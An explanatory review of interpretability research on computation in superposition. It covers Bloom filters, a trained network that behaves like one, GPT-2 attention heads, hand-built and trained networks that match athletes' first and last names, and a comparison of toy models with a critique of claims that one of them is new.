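A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, is a compact way to record which items belong to a set. It starts as a row of bits, all 0. A fixed random rule called a hash assigns a few positions to each item, and adding an item changes the bits at its positions to 1. If any bit at an item's positions is 0, the item is certainly not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is, but the result could be a false positive because other items may have set those bits.

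Suppose there are 50 bits and each item has five random positions. Three stored items set at most 15 bits, so the chance of a false positive, where all five positions of an item that wasn't stored are already set, is at most about 0.14%. If no two items share more than one position, a false positive requires at least five stored items. The same counting argument shows why codewords can identify up to four active features.

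Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network that seems to work this way. The input is a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network must give each of these tokens the same probability and all others zero, regardless of the weights in the sum. It has one ReLU layer with a residual connection, followed by a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far these probabilities are from the target.

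Almost every input weight takes one of two typical values, so each token has a binary hash that looks random. Gibson's proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. Adding the token vectors gives a positive number at every position that belongs to at least one input token's hash. Positions that several tokens share have larger numbers.
2. Each neuron subtracts whatever exceeds a fixed level, so that all these positions end up with about the same value.
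3. Each token's score counts how many of its own positions are filled. The input tokens all reach the maximum, and a token with one position missing falls clearly short.

The softmax then acts as a threshold. For example, a gap of 7 between two scores makes the lower-scoring option about 1,100 times less likely than the higher-scoring one.

The trained network also makes the same kind of mistakes as a Bloom filter. It usually gave nearly all the probability to the right tokens. In rare cases the hashes of the input tokens together covered the hash of another token, and that token received about the same probability as the right ones. The hashes in the input weights matched those in the output weights exactly. Overlap between the hashes of active tokens even helps here, because it fills fewer positions and so makes false positives less likely.

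The loss penalizes this kind of error lightly. If ten tokens are active and an eleventh wrongly joins them, the KL divergence is ln(11/10), about 0.1, while giving almost no probability to one of the right tokens could raise it far more. A Bloom filter likewise can wrongly include an item but never misses one that it contains.

Gibson can't fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, because the analysis of the weights predicts larger differences than the network produces. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that their own explanation has nearly the same gaps.

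Gibson does not claim that language models use Bloom filters to produce their outputs. The nearest evidence from real models concerns a different component, attention heads, which move information between words. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, identified heads that seem to check whether a token appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small, one head's error rate changed with the number of tokens as a classic Bloom filter's would. Two others made fewer errors than a classic filter of their size could, so the label doesn't fit all of them.

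### Pairs of first and last names

Two researchers studied the smallest of these tasks in 2026. The network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether together they name one of eight famous athletes. In their hand-built version, six neurons each recognise four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 1 if the last name does, then subtracts 1, so it fires only when both match. The output is the number of active neurons minus 2.5. A correct pair scores 0.5, while a mixed-up pair such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two neurons and scores −0.5 or less. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

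A trained network with six neurons used this method only in part. A couple of its neurons provided evidence for famous pairs, but others worked in twos in a way the researchers had not expected. They gave each first name its own number and the matching last name the negative of that number. A correct pair of names sums to zero, while any other pair gives a nonzero sum, which activates one of the two neurons and counts as evidence against a match.

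On its own, this trick needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a name. It stores the facts in the precise values of the weights, without any superposition. A network can therefore memorise far more facts than it has neurons without computing in superposition.

This bears on an argument by Heimersheim that language models probably memorise facts through computation in superposition. To name Michael Jordan's sport, a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", much like an AND, and GPT-2 knows more facts than it has neurons in the layers that probably store them. The two-neuron trick is a reason not to rely on that comparison alone. But the trick only shows whether some person matched, not which one, so a model could not use it to look up the person's sport.

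### Which differences matter

The table compares the networks with many outputs or many clauses.

| Task | Inputs | Targets | Step at the output | Loss | Shared neurons after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUs, clean target | Continuous | Continuous | None | Squared error | No |
| ReLUs, clean target | Continuous | Continuous | None | Fourth power | Yes |
| Absolute values | Continuous | Continuous | ReLU with a bias | Squared error, weighted by importance | Yes, with sparse inputs |
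| Pairwise ANDs | On/off | On/off | None | Root-mean-square error, weighted by case | Yes, but a random encoder does nearly as well |
| Logic formulas | On/off | One yes/no answer | Sigmoid | Cross-entropy | Yes, even when unnecessary |
| Finding the active tokens | Continuous | Equal probabilities | Softmax | KL divergence | Yes |

Only the first network combines a linear output with squared error that treats every target alike, and it is the only one that learned not to share neurons. The table compares different tasks from different groups, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, except for the two ReLU rows, where Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed only the loss.

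Discrete targets don't seem to be enough on their own. The AND targets are binary, yet with a linear readout and unweighted errors, sharing neurons could improve on the naive solution by only about two percentage points. Discreteness helps when there is also a threshold, which can remove small leaks from on/off values without making any correct answer wrong. With continuous values, a threshold would also remove small real signals. This may be why Gibson's network is almost exactly right on most inputs, while the L4 network is slightly wrong on nearly all of them.

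The loss also affects the kind of error a network makes. The L4 network makes many small errors, while Gibson's can make an occasional complete mistake, because a false positive adds little to the KL divergence.

### Whether there were earlier examples

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say in their abstract that "few" toy models of computation in superposition have arisen through training. In their introduction, they say there were none until Gibson's, which they describe as concurrent work. The weaker claim is fair, but the stronger one is hard to defend.

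The clearest counterexample is the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. They described the result as computation in superposition and showed neurons that each helped to compute several non-linear functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite the 2022 paper, but only for the storage of features. They do not cite Newgas or the trained logic networks of Adler and colleagues. Shi and colleagues count both the absolute-value network and the logic networks as trained examples.

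Each earlier case has a weakness, however. The importance weights make it unclear how many absolute values the 2022 network computes, and Elhage and colleagues explained only a version with limited sharing. Newgas's networks compute 4,950 functions with at most 1,000 neurons, but a frozen random encoder does nearly as well, so training may not have created the computation. The logic networks with four-input clauses do no better than one neuron per clause.

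The L4 network has a narrower claim to being new. Its targets are continuous, its outputs are linear and its features all count equally, so neither an output threshold nor importance weights can explain why its features share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared it with baselines that don't share neurons and rebuilt most of its performance from a short description of the code. None of the earlier studies of trained networks combines all of these properties and tests.
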